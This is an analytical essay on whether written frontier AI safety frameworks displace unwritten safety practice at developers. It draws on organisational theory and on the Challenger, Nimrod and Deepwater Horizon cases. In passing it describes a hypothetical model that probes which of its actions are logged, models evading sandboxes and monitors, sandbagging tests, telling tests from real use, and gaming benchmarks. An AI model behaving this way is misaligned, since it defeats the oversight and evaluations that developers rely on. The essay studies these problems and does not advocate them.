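# Do written safety frameworks at AI developers displace unwritten safety practice?

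## What counts as displacement, and what the frameworks contain

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable AI models. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, counts twelve developers with one at the end of 2025. Critics usually ask whether these policies are strict enough and whether companies keep to them. Safety work also includes unwritten practice, such as judgement, informal warnings and the habit of stopping when something looks wrong. Researchers who study accidents in other industries have long suspected that written procedure can crowd out such practice. It is hard to settle whether this happens at AI developers, partly because people use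 the same complaint for several different failures.

In a hypothetical case, a researcher is reading transcripts from a training run in which a model practises long software tasks. In a few dozen of them, the model fails its task, abandons it, and uses its remaining steps to find out which of its actions are logged. It does no damage. No required test covers the behaviour, and the model's scores on the required tests look normal. If she halts the run, expensive hardware will sit idle and a release may be delayed, perhaps over a quirk in one task's instructions. If she lets it continue, the behaviour may become harder to train away. Her decision will depend largely on whether she can get a colleague to check the transcripts that afternoon, and on what happened to the last person who stopped a run unnecessarily.

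### Knowledge that people hold and do not write down

Codification means turning a practice into written steps, thresholds or documents that someone else can check. Unwritten practice is safety work that rests on skill, judgement or shared habit and appears in no required document. The researcher's reading of transcripts is unwritten practice if nobody told her to do it.

Her sense that these particular transcripts are odd is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people cannot fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), observing that people can pick one familiar face out of a thousand but cannot explain how they do it. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished three kinds. "Relational" tacit knowledge could be written down, but its holders keep it secret, lack the time, or do not realise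 that others need it. The second kind is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle, where a written account of the physics does not help the rider. Collective tacit knowledge is the hardest to write down, because people pick it up only by living among others who have it. Collins's example was driving in traffic, where good judgement depends on local custom.

The researcher draws on more than one of these. She could write down in an afternoon which logs to open and how to search them. She learned from colleagues how much alarm is reasonable at this company about this sort of model. A company that loses the first kind of knowledge can write it down again as long as someone remembers it, but it would have to redevelop the second kind over time.

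Safety culture is the wider term for the shared habits and expectations that determine whether people notice, report and act on danger. Nuclear regulators brought the phrase into use after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. In the invented case, it includes whether the researcher's manager thanks her for a false alarm.

### What developers put in writing

METR compared the twelve policies in December 2025 and found nine common elements. Six of the policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, contained all nine.

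| Element | What the developer commits to | Policies (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protecting the trained model's files from theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Refusal training, monitoring and access limits against misuse | 12 |
| Halting deployment | Conditions for holding back a release | 9 |
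| Halting development | Conditions for stopping further training | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Testing hard enough not to underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When, and how often, to test | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and outside oversight | 12 |
| Updates | Revising the policy over time | 12 |

The commitments vary a good deal in how easily an outsider could check them. xAI would accept a model for deployment if it answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark. Naver, a South Korean company, planned to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because it wanted flexibility while the science was young. Google DeepMind relies on a safety case, a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An internal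 body must find the argument adequate before release.

A numerical target is easy to check but encourages Goodharting, which means meeting the letter of a target in ways that defeat its purpose. For example, a developer could train a model to refuse the questions in a benchmark without stopping it from answering the same questions when they are reworded. Public commitments can also act as a forcing function, which makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. A developer that promises to halt at a threshold has a reason to prepare safeguards before reaching it.

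### One chain, from threat to sign-off

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the policy, sets out the whole sequence in unusual detail. Cybersecurity is the best example because OpenAI has since placed a model at the top level in that category.

The sequence begins with a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm. By severe harm OpenAI means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or beyond remedy. In cybersecurity the worry is mainly that a model could automate attacks at scale, but OpenAI also considers a model that slips past the company's own sandboxes and monitors. (A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment.)

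The word "measurable" in that list matters because OpenAI puts dangers it cannot yet measure rigorously into "Research Categories", for which it promises further study and some conditional precautions. These categories include deliberate underperformance on tests and a model's tendency to undermine its own safeguards. The log-reading model in the invented case would fall under them, if the framework covered it at all.

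OpenAI then sets capability thresholds for each tracked category. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can, for example, automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

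Staff run automated evaluations on every covered model, with scores fixed in advance to indicate that a threshold may be near. If the results leave doubt, staff can do "deep dives" such as attacks by human experts or studies by outside evaluators. Staff send the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, a Capabilities Report containing the automated results and any "noteworthy observations" that affect how the results are interpreted.

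Under OpenAI's framework, a separate report on safeguards lists the ways harm could occur, the control for each, evidence that the controls work, and the remaining risk. Models that reach the High capability threshold must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. Models that reach Critical must also have them during development. The 2025 text did not yet define the safeguards for Critical, and instead called for halting further development until OpenAI had specified a standard.

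The Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient, but it cannot block anything. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision, may accept the remaining risk, and may decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI applied this chain to a model called Astra in the summer of 2026. Early in August it announced that preliminary tests could not rule out the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company then paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, before it had made a final determination. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules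 after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on 18 August that the update was under way and that Astra was already close to the Critical threshold. After further evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold. People had to work out much of what Critical required while they were already dealing with Astra.

### What leaves a record

Much of this chain produces written records. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that reach the Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. For major releases, it publishes the scope of its tests, the results and the reasons for deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is long enough that the part on the tracked capabilities begins after about seventy pages on other matters, including whether the model respects warnings and whether it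 communicates with other agents when it should not. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) also published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California and EU rules, while the Preparedness Framework continued to cover internal practices that go beyond the law.

The frameworks rely on judgement at nearly every step. OpenAI describes the finding that a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, and somebody must decide when the remaining risk is small enough. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the 2025 version, a critic objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the policy commits the company to little. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, is more favourable, arguing that such documents, including Anthropic's policy, leave discretion with people and make its use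 reviewable. Anthropic's policy has changed quickly, from version 2.2 in METR's comparison to version 3.4 in METR's *Published company policies*, and now relies heavily on recurring Risk Reports that named executives approve. Samadi works from published documents, so he can show where a company has placed its discretion but not how staff use it from day to day.

These provisions offer little help to the researcher with the odd transcripts. OpenAI's formal channel lets any employee raise concerns about violations of the policy or about how the company carries it out, but a strange training run doesn't violate the policy. She could offer her finding as a noteworthy observation if someone is compiling a report. But OpenAI's 2025 tests apply mainly to deployments, and the company examines a model during development only when its forecasts justify it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from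 November 2026, starts earlier in a model's life, with sandboxes during research. Sandboxes limit what the model can reach, but someone still has to notice that the transcripts are strange.

Outside review may not uncover concerns that employees keep to themselves. In version 2.2 of its safety policy, Anthropic promised a third-party review roughly once a year, covering procedural compliance, "not substantive outcomes". A reviewer working on those terms can confirm that a report exists and went to the right people, but can't know whether its writer saw something worrying and left it out.

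### Four conditions for a claim of displacement

Displacement is a decline in an unwritten practice that is caused by codifying other practices. Several theories of organisations predict it, but a prediction is no evidence that it happened at a given company. A claim that it did must meet four conditions:

1. The practice existed before the company codified its safety work.
2. The practice declined afterwards.
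3. Work on the framework drew away the time, reward or standing that had kept the practice alive.
4. Growth, competition or the departure of key people does not explain the decline better.

The first condition is hard to meet because unwritten practice leaves few traces. Old chat logs and dated emails help, as does testimony, though people who have left a company may remember its early days too fondly. For the second condition, a habit that was already fading when the framework was introduced counts against the claim of displacement.

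The third concerns causation, and showing that formal safeguards use resources does not establish it. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*, an OpenAI vice-president, Amelia Glaese, warned that the measures might sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. Neither shows that anyone stopped reading transcripts as a result. Better evidence would be a promotion system that credits completed test reports and ignores halted runs, or managers who answer a warning by asking which threshold it concerns.

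As for the fourth, developers adopted their frameworks while hiring fast and competing with one another, and either could also explain almost any decline since 2023. The most useful comparison would be between two teams that grew at the same rate under the same commercial pressure, where only one had to follow the framework.

Some changes do not count as displacement. If a company writes down the transcript-reading habit and people keep doing it, the practice has survived in written form. OpenAI's 2025 decision to lower the priority of safety drills in favour of continuous expert attacks on its safeguards does not count either, because both practices were written.

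### Failures that resemble displacement

Suppose the researcher lets the run continue and the behaviour later causes harm. Four different histories could lie behind that outcome.

In a case of displacement, she would once have stopped the run with her manager's backing, but now her manager focuses on the required tests and her own appraisal depends on them. In a case of decoupling, the written policy has little effect on daily work. For example, the company requires a review of every anomaly, but staff fill in the form after the release. A scope gap is a risk that the written rules never covered, whether or not any practice was lost. Here, nobody at the company looked for this behaviour before or after the framework was introduced. Practice can also be lost for other reasons. For example, the company tripled its training runs, and the two colleagues who used to read transcripts left for a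 competitor.

It matters which history is true, because a remedy for one can make another worse. Adding a required test is a sensible response to a scope gap. Under displacement, the same test takes still more time from the people who were noticing problems, and under decoupling it adds paperwork. More than one history can be true at once, and in a large company this is probably usual.

Displacement can also occur while a company becomes safer overall. In a hypothetical year with ten dangerous behaviours, formal tests could detect seven, and nobody has thought to test for the other three. Before the framework, alert staff catch two of the seven and two of the three, four in all. Afterwards, the tests catch all seven, but the staff are busy with reports and catch none of the other three. The company now catches seven instead of four, but it misses every behaviour that nobody foresaw. This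 example assumes that the tests work perfectly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If the tests caught only four of the seven, the company would catch the same total as it did before the framework.

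## Theories of written rules and unwritten practice, 1940 to 2000

Between 1940 and 2000, social scientists proposed several reasons why written rules might weaken unwritten practice. They mostly studied government offices, schools, hospitals and factories. Others disagreed, arguing that staff file the paperwork and carry on much as before, or that good rules help skilled people work better.

### Loyalty to the rule

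In a 1940 essay, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton tried to explain why conscientious officials so often fail the people they serve. An office that handles thousands of cases needs predictable staff, so it trains them to follow its rules. The training only works if staff also feel strongly about doing their duty and staying within their authority. Merton thought that organisations instil more of this feeling than they need, as engineers build bridges stronger than the expected load requires. Staff then transfer their loyalty from the purpose of the rules to the rules themselves. When a case comes up that the rule-makers did not foresee, staff apply the rules anyway and seldom realise that anything has gone wrong.

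In what Merton called the displacement of goals, people come to treat following a rule as the goal itself, which can lead them to drop practices that served the rule's original aim. At an AI developer, for example, a reviewer might send back a report of strange transcripts because the template has no field for them.

His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau counted his months in Antarctica as an absence, although he had travelled on an American ship to an American base. Officials would not treat the base as American soil because that would have meant taking a position on an international question outside their authority.

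This is an anecdote, and Merton offered no measurements. He also tied the effect to careers with lifetime employment, promotion by seniority and a pension. AI researchers who can easily find work elsewhere have much less reason to become attached to one employer's procedures. His account may fit a compliance department better, if its staff have built their careers on running the framework.

### Rules kept for show

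Earlier researchers had repeatedly found that organisations often break their own rules. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why organisations keep writing them. They concluded that formal rules and departments bring legitimacy. Courts, insurers and the public expect a responsible company to have a safety department, and a company without one looks negligent even if its record is good. A no-smoking sign helps protect a firm from a charge of negligence even if no one enforces it.

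But general rules often suit particular jobs badly. Strict enforcement would slow the work down, and close inspection would record every mismatch, so managers loosen the connection between the rules and the work. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals and leave them alone, set vague goals, and turn inspection into a formality. Hospitals, for example, treat patients but try to ignore information on how many they cure. People inside and outside the organisation still assume that everyone is competent and acting in good faith.

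Unwritten practice does well under these conditions. Staff settle problems among themselves, and colleagues value people who can get things done in spite of the rules. A researcher with odd transcripts, for example, could still get someone to check them that afternoon. The danger is that outsiders credit the framework for safety that depends on who happens to be in the office. Meyer and Rowan did expect one loss inside the organisation, which was that its leaders would spend more time on public image and less on coordinating the work. They tested none of this and ended by proposing studies for others to do.

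They expected decoupling mainly where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Preventing catastrophes is an example, since an uneventful year looks the same whether a company was careful or lucky.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, looked for signs of decoupling in AI developers' safety frameworks. He traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and checked whether each developer's own account of the revision identified the material changes. If companies separate what they display from what they do, they should be less likely to disclose unflattering changes. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger launch decision, offered a more innocent explanation for such gaps, which is that nobody in a specialised organisation sees the whole picture. On her account, developers would omit some changes, but not unflattering ones more often than others.

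Zhu found that the accounts did not identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. This favours decoupling, with reservations. Overall, 64% of changes went unidentified, but the share falls to 30% if a vague mention counts as disclosure. AI models did the first coding and the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The study compares only public documents, so it cannot show whether daily work followed them.

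In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power examined the spread of auditing in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. Auditors can't watch every operation or judge every piece of research, so they mostly check an organisation's own controls, such as records, procedures and sign-offs. Organisations then have to build controls that auditors can check. The annual review of procedural compliance under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was an audit of this type.

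Power thought that organisations could respond to audits in two ways. They can decouple, by giving a special unit the job of satisfying the auditors so that everyone else can get on with their work. Or the audit can "colonise" the organisation, meaning that staff adopt the auditors' categories as their own idea of good work. British universities, for instance, had to submit their research for periodic grading. Academics gained credit for publications, but little for reviewing colleagues' papers or organising conferences, although research depends on both. Colonisation counts as displacement here if people do less of the uncredited work as a result. Power had many examples of the pressure, but much less evidence on how far academics had given up such work.

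### Effort follows measurement

Economists studied the same problem through pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. They began with a dispute over linking teachers' pay to test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover.

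In the simplest version of the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills (t₁) and higher-order thinking (t₂). The school sees only a test score x, which equals t₁ plus random error with variance σ². It pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each point of the score. Let B be the value of the teaching, C the teacher's personal cost of effort, and r the teacher's dislike of risk. The school and the teacher together gain

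B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ²

where the last term is the cost of making the teacher's income depend partly on luck. The teacher works on each task until a little more effort would cost more than it earns. The bonus that maximises the joint gain is then

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the teacher does more of it. C₁₂ measures how much more tiring one task becomes as the teacher does more of the other.

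The argument depends mostly on the numerator. If the tasks compete for time, C₁₂ is positive, and each unit of test preparation that the school pays for displaces some higher-order teaching. The term B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂ is the value of the lost teaching. When it exceeds B₁, the best bonus is zero or negative, although test preparation is useful in itself. If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the school should pay a larger bonus. Safety testing may sometimes work this way, because someone who has spent a week running required tests on a model may be quicker to notice an odd transcript.

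Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a stronger result for a case in which the unmeasured work is essential. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but courtesy and attention to detail are much harder to measure. If the job is worthless without some attention to detail, a fixed fee is best, even if the builder does not mind risk, because any bonus for speed makes the builder put all their effort into speed. The proof assumes that people enjoy working up to a point and, within that limit, are willing to divide their time as the client asks, so the unmeasured work depends on their goodwill.

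The evidence in the article is mostly about contracts. Electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than independent agents, when they found individual sales hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of very similar company-owned outlets typically had no explicit bonus. Firms seem to avoid strong incentives where they can't measure everything that matters, as the model predicts. These patterns don't show how much unmeasured work people stop doing when an incentive is badly chosen.

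Suppose, as a made-up example, that a safety team's results equal the square root of measured effort multiplied by unmeasured effort, both in days.

| Illustration | Total days | Measured | Unmeasured | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the framework | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Company rewards only measured work | 10 | 9 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Same proportions, larger team | 16 | 14.4 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Larger team, milder shift | 16 | 12 | 4 | 6.9 |

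When the company rewards only measured work, the score visible to managers and auditors rises from 5 to 9 while safety falls from 5 to 3. Adding six days of work brings safety almost back to 5, even if staff divide their time in the same proportions. If they instead spend 12 days on measured work and 4 on unmeasured work, safety rises to about 6.9. The company is then safer than it was originally, even though some displacement has occurred, with unmeasured work falling from 5 days to 4. With 16 days in total, safety drops below its original level only if unmeasured work falls below about 1.75 days.

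These results depend heavily on multiplying the two kinds of effort, which makes each useless without the other. If safety were their sum, moving four days from one to the other would make no difference. Adding is the closer approximation for a developer whose tests already cover most dangers. Multiplying is closer where the tests miss a lot, or where someone has to notice a danger before anyone can write a test for it.

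Holmstrom and Milgrom also proposed that employers put easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, and offer strong rewards only in the first. An AI developer could, for example, have a few people read transcripts on a fixed salary with no quota of reports. This remedy is limited because some tasks are hard to separate. A factory worker can trade care for speed, and researchers often notice strange behaviour while running a required test.

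### What people infer from a penalty

Rules can also change what people believe others expect of them. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over twenty weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay when they were late. The researchers counted late pick-ups throughout the study. After four weeks they introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres of 10 shekels per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. A babysitter then cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. They removed the fine for the last four weeks.

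At the centres with the fine, late pick-ups averaged 8.0 a week per centre before the fine, 16.4 while it was in force and 18.7 after it ended. At the four other centres, the averages were 10.0, 9.2 and 8.3 over the same periods.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that the fine gave parents information about how centres would respond to lateness. The original contract did not mention lateness, so parents could not rule out something drastic, such as the centre expelling their child. The fine gave them reason to think that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. Lateness rose over several weeks, which fits the idea that parents were testing how much lateness the centres would tolerate. They would still have known what they had learned after the fine ended.

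Many readers concluded instead from the study that payment crowded out a sense of obligation. On this view, parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher late, and the fine turned the teacher's favour into a service they could buy. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, tried to separate these explanations by describing a similar day-care centre to people recruited online. Their respondents expected less lateness with a fine and showed no sign of the predicted change in moral concerns. People may behave differently when they are stuck at work than when they answer questions about an imaginary centre, so the survey does not overturn the field study. But the field study covered ten centres in one part of one city, and Gneezy and Rustichini themselves thought a very large fine would probably have stopped the lateness.

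Applying this to safety frameworks takes some guesswork, since a fine punishes bad conduct while a framework mostly requires good conduct. Researchers who once worried about how colleagues would react if they ignored a strange transcript might read the framework and conclude that ignoring the transcript has no consequences. A manager could correct that belief by saying that the framework's list of tests is incomplete. If researchers have instead come to see safety as another department's service, an announcement probably won't change much.

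### Know-how that does not fit the scheme

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that central authorities simplify the world so that they can count and control it, and that they overlook practical knowledge when they do. Foresters in Prussia and Saxony, for example, replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species to make timber yields predictable. The first generation of trees grew well on soil that the old forest had built up. Later plantings did much worse, because the foresters had removed the undergrowth, dead wood and mix of species that kept the soil fertile.

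Scott used the Greek word *metis* for practical knowledge that people gain through long experience of a particular setting. A harbour pilot, for instance, knows the tides and sandbanks of one port. Scott argued that formal schemes depend on such knowledge even when their designers make no allowance for it. Taxi drivers in Paris could therefore protest by following the traffic code exactly, which brought traffic to a standstill. When authorities suppress the informal practice or stop people from passing it on, the scheme may keep working for a while on knowledge left by earlier generations.

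Something similar could happen with safety frameworks. The first people to run one learned to examine models before it existed, and may keep noticing things it doesn't require them to look for. Their successors might learn only the required tests, so the damage could take years to appear. But Scott chose his cases because they were disasters, and he thought the worst disasters also needed an authoritarian state and a population too weak to resist. AI researchers, by contrast, can argue with management, resign or talk to journalists.

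### Written rules that preserve and help

A serious weakness of unwritten practice is that it disappears when the people who know it leave. If two colleagues who read transcripts join a competitor, a written guide gives their successors somewhere to start. Writing also lets others find mistakes in habits that the people who follow them have never examined, and it spreads useful methods beyond the office where someone invented them.

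Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi were optimistic about putting unwritten skill into writing in *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995). In one of their examples, engineers at the Japanese company Matsushita could not get a bread-making machine to knead dough properly. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, trained with the head baker of an Osaka hotel and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. Her team turned that movement into a specification, and the company built a machine that could do it. The baker lost nothing by this, but Tanaka had to learn the skill by doing it before she could describe it, so the company needed both the apprenticeship and the specification.

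Adler and Borys (1996), in *Two Types of Bureaucracy*, tried to reconcile two bodies of research. Some studies had found that formal rules stifle creativity and make employees dissatisfied. Others had found that rules reduce stress by giving people guidance and making their responsibilities clear. Adler and Borys argued that the effects depend on the kind of rules as well as the number. Coercive rules are meant to force compliance from people whom management does not trust. Enabling rules help capable people do their work. They have four features:

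- Staff can repair a procedure when it breaks down, and management treats the breakdown as a chance to improve it.
- Staff can see the reasons for each step.
- Staff can see how their part fits into the whole process.
- Staff can adapt the procedure to the case in front of them.

Under coercive rules, a tester runs a fixed list of checks and needs permission to depart from it. Under enabling rules, the tester knows which threat each check addresses and can add a new check the same day. The space for "noteworthy observations" in OpenAI's Capabilities Reports could be enabling if staff believe someone will act on what they write there.

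The distinction is probably less clear in practice. In *The Sociological Ambivalence of Bureaucracy* (2012), Adler argued that even employees who find bureaucracy enabling usually experience it as coercive at the same time. Outside scrutiny adds to the difficulty, because a procedure that can be changed in an afternoon suits staff but is harder for an auditor to check than one that stays the same all year.

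### Telling the theories apart

Several of these theories predict that researchers will read fewer transcripts after a developer adopts a framework, so a decline alone would not show which theory is right.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Goal displacement | Staff defend a rule in cases where it plainly fails, even when they gain nothing by it |
| Decoupling | Suspending the framework changes little in daily work |
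| Colonisation by audit | Staff describe good safety work in the auditors' terms, even in private |
| Multitask incentives | Unmeasured work recovers soon after the company stops rewarding measured work |
| Changed beliefs or obligations | Unmeasured work stays low after the requirement or reward ends |
| Loss of practical know-how | Results hold up at first, then worsen as experienced staff leave |
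| Enabling rules | New staff raise more unexpected concerns than they did before the framework |

Multitask incentives and crowding out are the easiest theories to confuse, because in both cases people respond to a reward or penalty. A company could tell them apart by changing one team's reward for a few months and then changing it back. If researchers return to reading transcripts, they had only lacked time or credit. If they don't, the company has changed their sense of what the job involves, or taught them that nobody minds if they skip the reading.

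Displacement seems most likely when the same people do the measured and unmeasured work and have no spare time. It is also more likely when pay or promotion depends on the measured work, and when staff cannot change the rules. Extra people make it much less likely, and so does overlap between the tasks, where being good at testing also makes someone better at noticing surprises.

A company that ignores its written framework has a decoupling problem, but the framework takes little time away from other work. If regulators or auditors then insist on full records, the company has to put considerable effort into producing them, and some of that effort may come from the people who were reading transcripts. Closer scrutiny can therefore fix decoupling but displace unwritten practice, particularly if auditors check only whether staff followed the procedure and don't ask what else they noticed.

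## Safety paperwork in high-risk industries, 1986 to 2020

By the 1980s, the organisations that ran spacecraft, military aircraft, railways and oil rigs had written down much of their safety practice. After major accidents, investigators read these organisations' internal documents and questioned their staff, so the record is much fuller than it is for AI developers. Several of the best-known inquiries describe paperwork that did little for safety, but an inquiry showing that paperwork displaced better practices is much harder to find.

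### Challenger and the rules that staff followed

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its seven crew members died. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. The night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued against launching in such cold weather. A presidential commission concluded that NASA managers had gone ahead under pressure to keep to a schedule and had broken the agency's own rules.

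In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), Diane Vaughan recalled that she began with the same assumption, because she was collecting cases of organisational misconduct. She worked through more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and her own interviews with engineers and managers. In the thirteenth month, she examined the most controversial violations and found that the staff had followed NASA's rules. For example, NASA put a "launch constraint" on the boosters in 1985 after severe O-ring damage, and the project manager waived it before each later flight. A NASA waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review and justified an exception, but the commissioners took "waive" to mean "ignore".

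Vaughan called this pattern the normalisation of deviance. Engineers would find unexpected O-ring damage after a flight and treat it as a possible danger. They would analyse it, conclude that the joint could tolerate that much damage, and record it as an acceptable risk. When the next flight returned safely, the decision became a precedent for accepting the same damage again, and over the years they accepted more damage. The engineers who opposed the final launch had produced these earlier assessments.

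Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for information that disappears between groups although nobody hides it. NASA reviewed each launch in four tiers. In the lowest, engineers spent a day arguing over thick packages of charts. By the top tier, the material had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and it no longer included the contradictory data. Outside safety regulators visited too rarely to make up for this.

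Formal vocabulary also made warnings harder to recognise. In 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster company, warned of a "catastrophe" in a memo. The commissioners later read this as a strong warning, but NASA used the word as an official grade for the effects of a failure, and over 700 shuttle parts had the same grade. This formal use had made the word useless for raising the alarm, so staff who were really worried told each other instead that they might have "a long day", a phrase only insiders could understand.

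Boisjoly had examined a booster from a cold launch a year earlier and seen blackened grease between its seals. He told the commission that when NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he could not. Managers expected numbers and gave little weight to an experienced engineer's unease. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* also attributes the engineers' failure to persuade managers to a lack of data.

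The case for displacement is weak. Vaughan traced the decline of NASA's more purely technical culture to budget decisions by the White House and Congress, which led the agency to speed up launches and watch costs. One booster manager remembered being buried in procedural work, but there was so much of it because NASA was launching more often. Boisjoly also objected that Vaughan's account made the engineers "sound like puppets".

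NASA responded to the accident by adding procedures. It recorded every anomaly, let engineers attend all tiers of the launch review and had astronauts sign the final authorisation. In February 2003 another seven people died when the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth. It broke up because insulating foam, which had come loose on many earlier flights, had struck its wing during launch.

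In *System Effects*, Vaughan drew on her work for the Columbia inquiry to explain why the reforms had failed. NASA's new central safety office lacked authority over the safety staff at its space centres, who were funded by the activities they oversaw. Later budget decisions undid other improvements. She also found that staff who had followed all the rules believed they had done everything possible for safety. Paperwork can therefore weaken judgement even when it takes no time away from it, because people feel they have already settled whether something is safe. But she described this belief as common to both accidents, so it isn't evidence that the extra procedures made things worse.

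### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft called Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fire most probably started when fuel touched a very hot air duct. The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod that should have identified this hazard. The work took nearly four years, from 2001 to 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to findings from the inquiry into the crash quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

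Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The people involved assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe anyway, so they treated the work as form-filling. They missed the warning when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004.

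Haddon-Cave thought these faults were common in military safety cases. His list of them, which Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces, includes routine outsourcing to consultants who might never have seen the aircraft and too little say for the crews who flew it. It also includes writers starting from the desired answer, that the aircraft was safe, and auditors checking how a document was produced more than whether it was right. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, later described a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

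That phrase suggests displacement, and there is some evidence that an older habit had declined. A former senior officer told the inquiry that people once had to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they had to be on top of their budgets to get ahead. But he blamed financial targets, and Haddon-Cave largely agreed. In a 2013 speech, *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, Haddon-Cave listed the reorganisation and cuts of 2000 to 2005 separately from the outsourced safety case. The cuts and the safety case happened at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much attention the paperwork itself took away. The safety case looks mostly like decoupling, since the people producing it had already decided the aircraft was safe.

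Haddon-Cave also believed that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and saved the aircraft. Skilled people had flown and maintained Nimrods for decades without recognising the danger, so for this hazard the paperwork displaced no better unwritten practice. He recommended shorter safety cases, produced in house with front-line staff and revised as experience accumulated. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). The government rejected his proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases", which was meant partly to stop writers from assuming that the system was safe. An AI developer could make the same mistake by writing a safety case after it has decided to release a model.

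### Injury rates on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers. In *Management Walk-Arounds*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2011) described a visit by four company executives who had arrived by helicopter about seven hours earlier and were still on their "management visibility tour" when the well blew out. In the hours before the blowout, there were several signs that oil and gas were already getting past the well's barriers.

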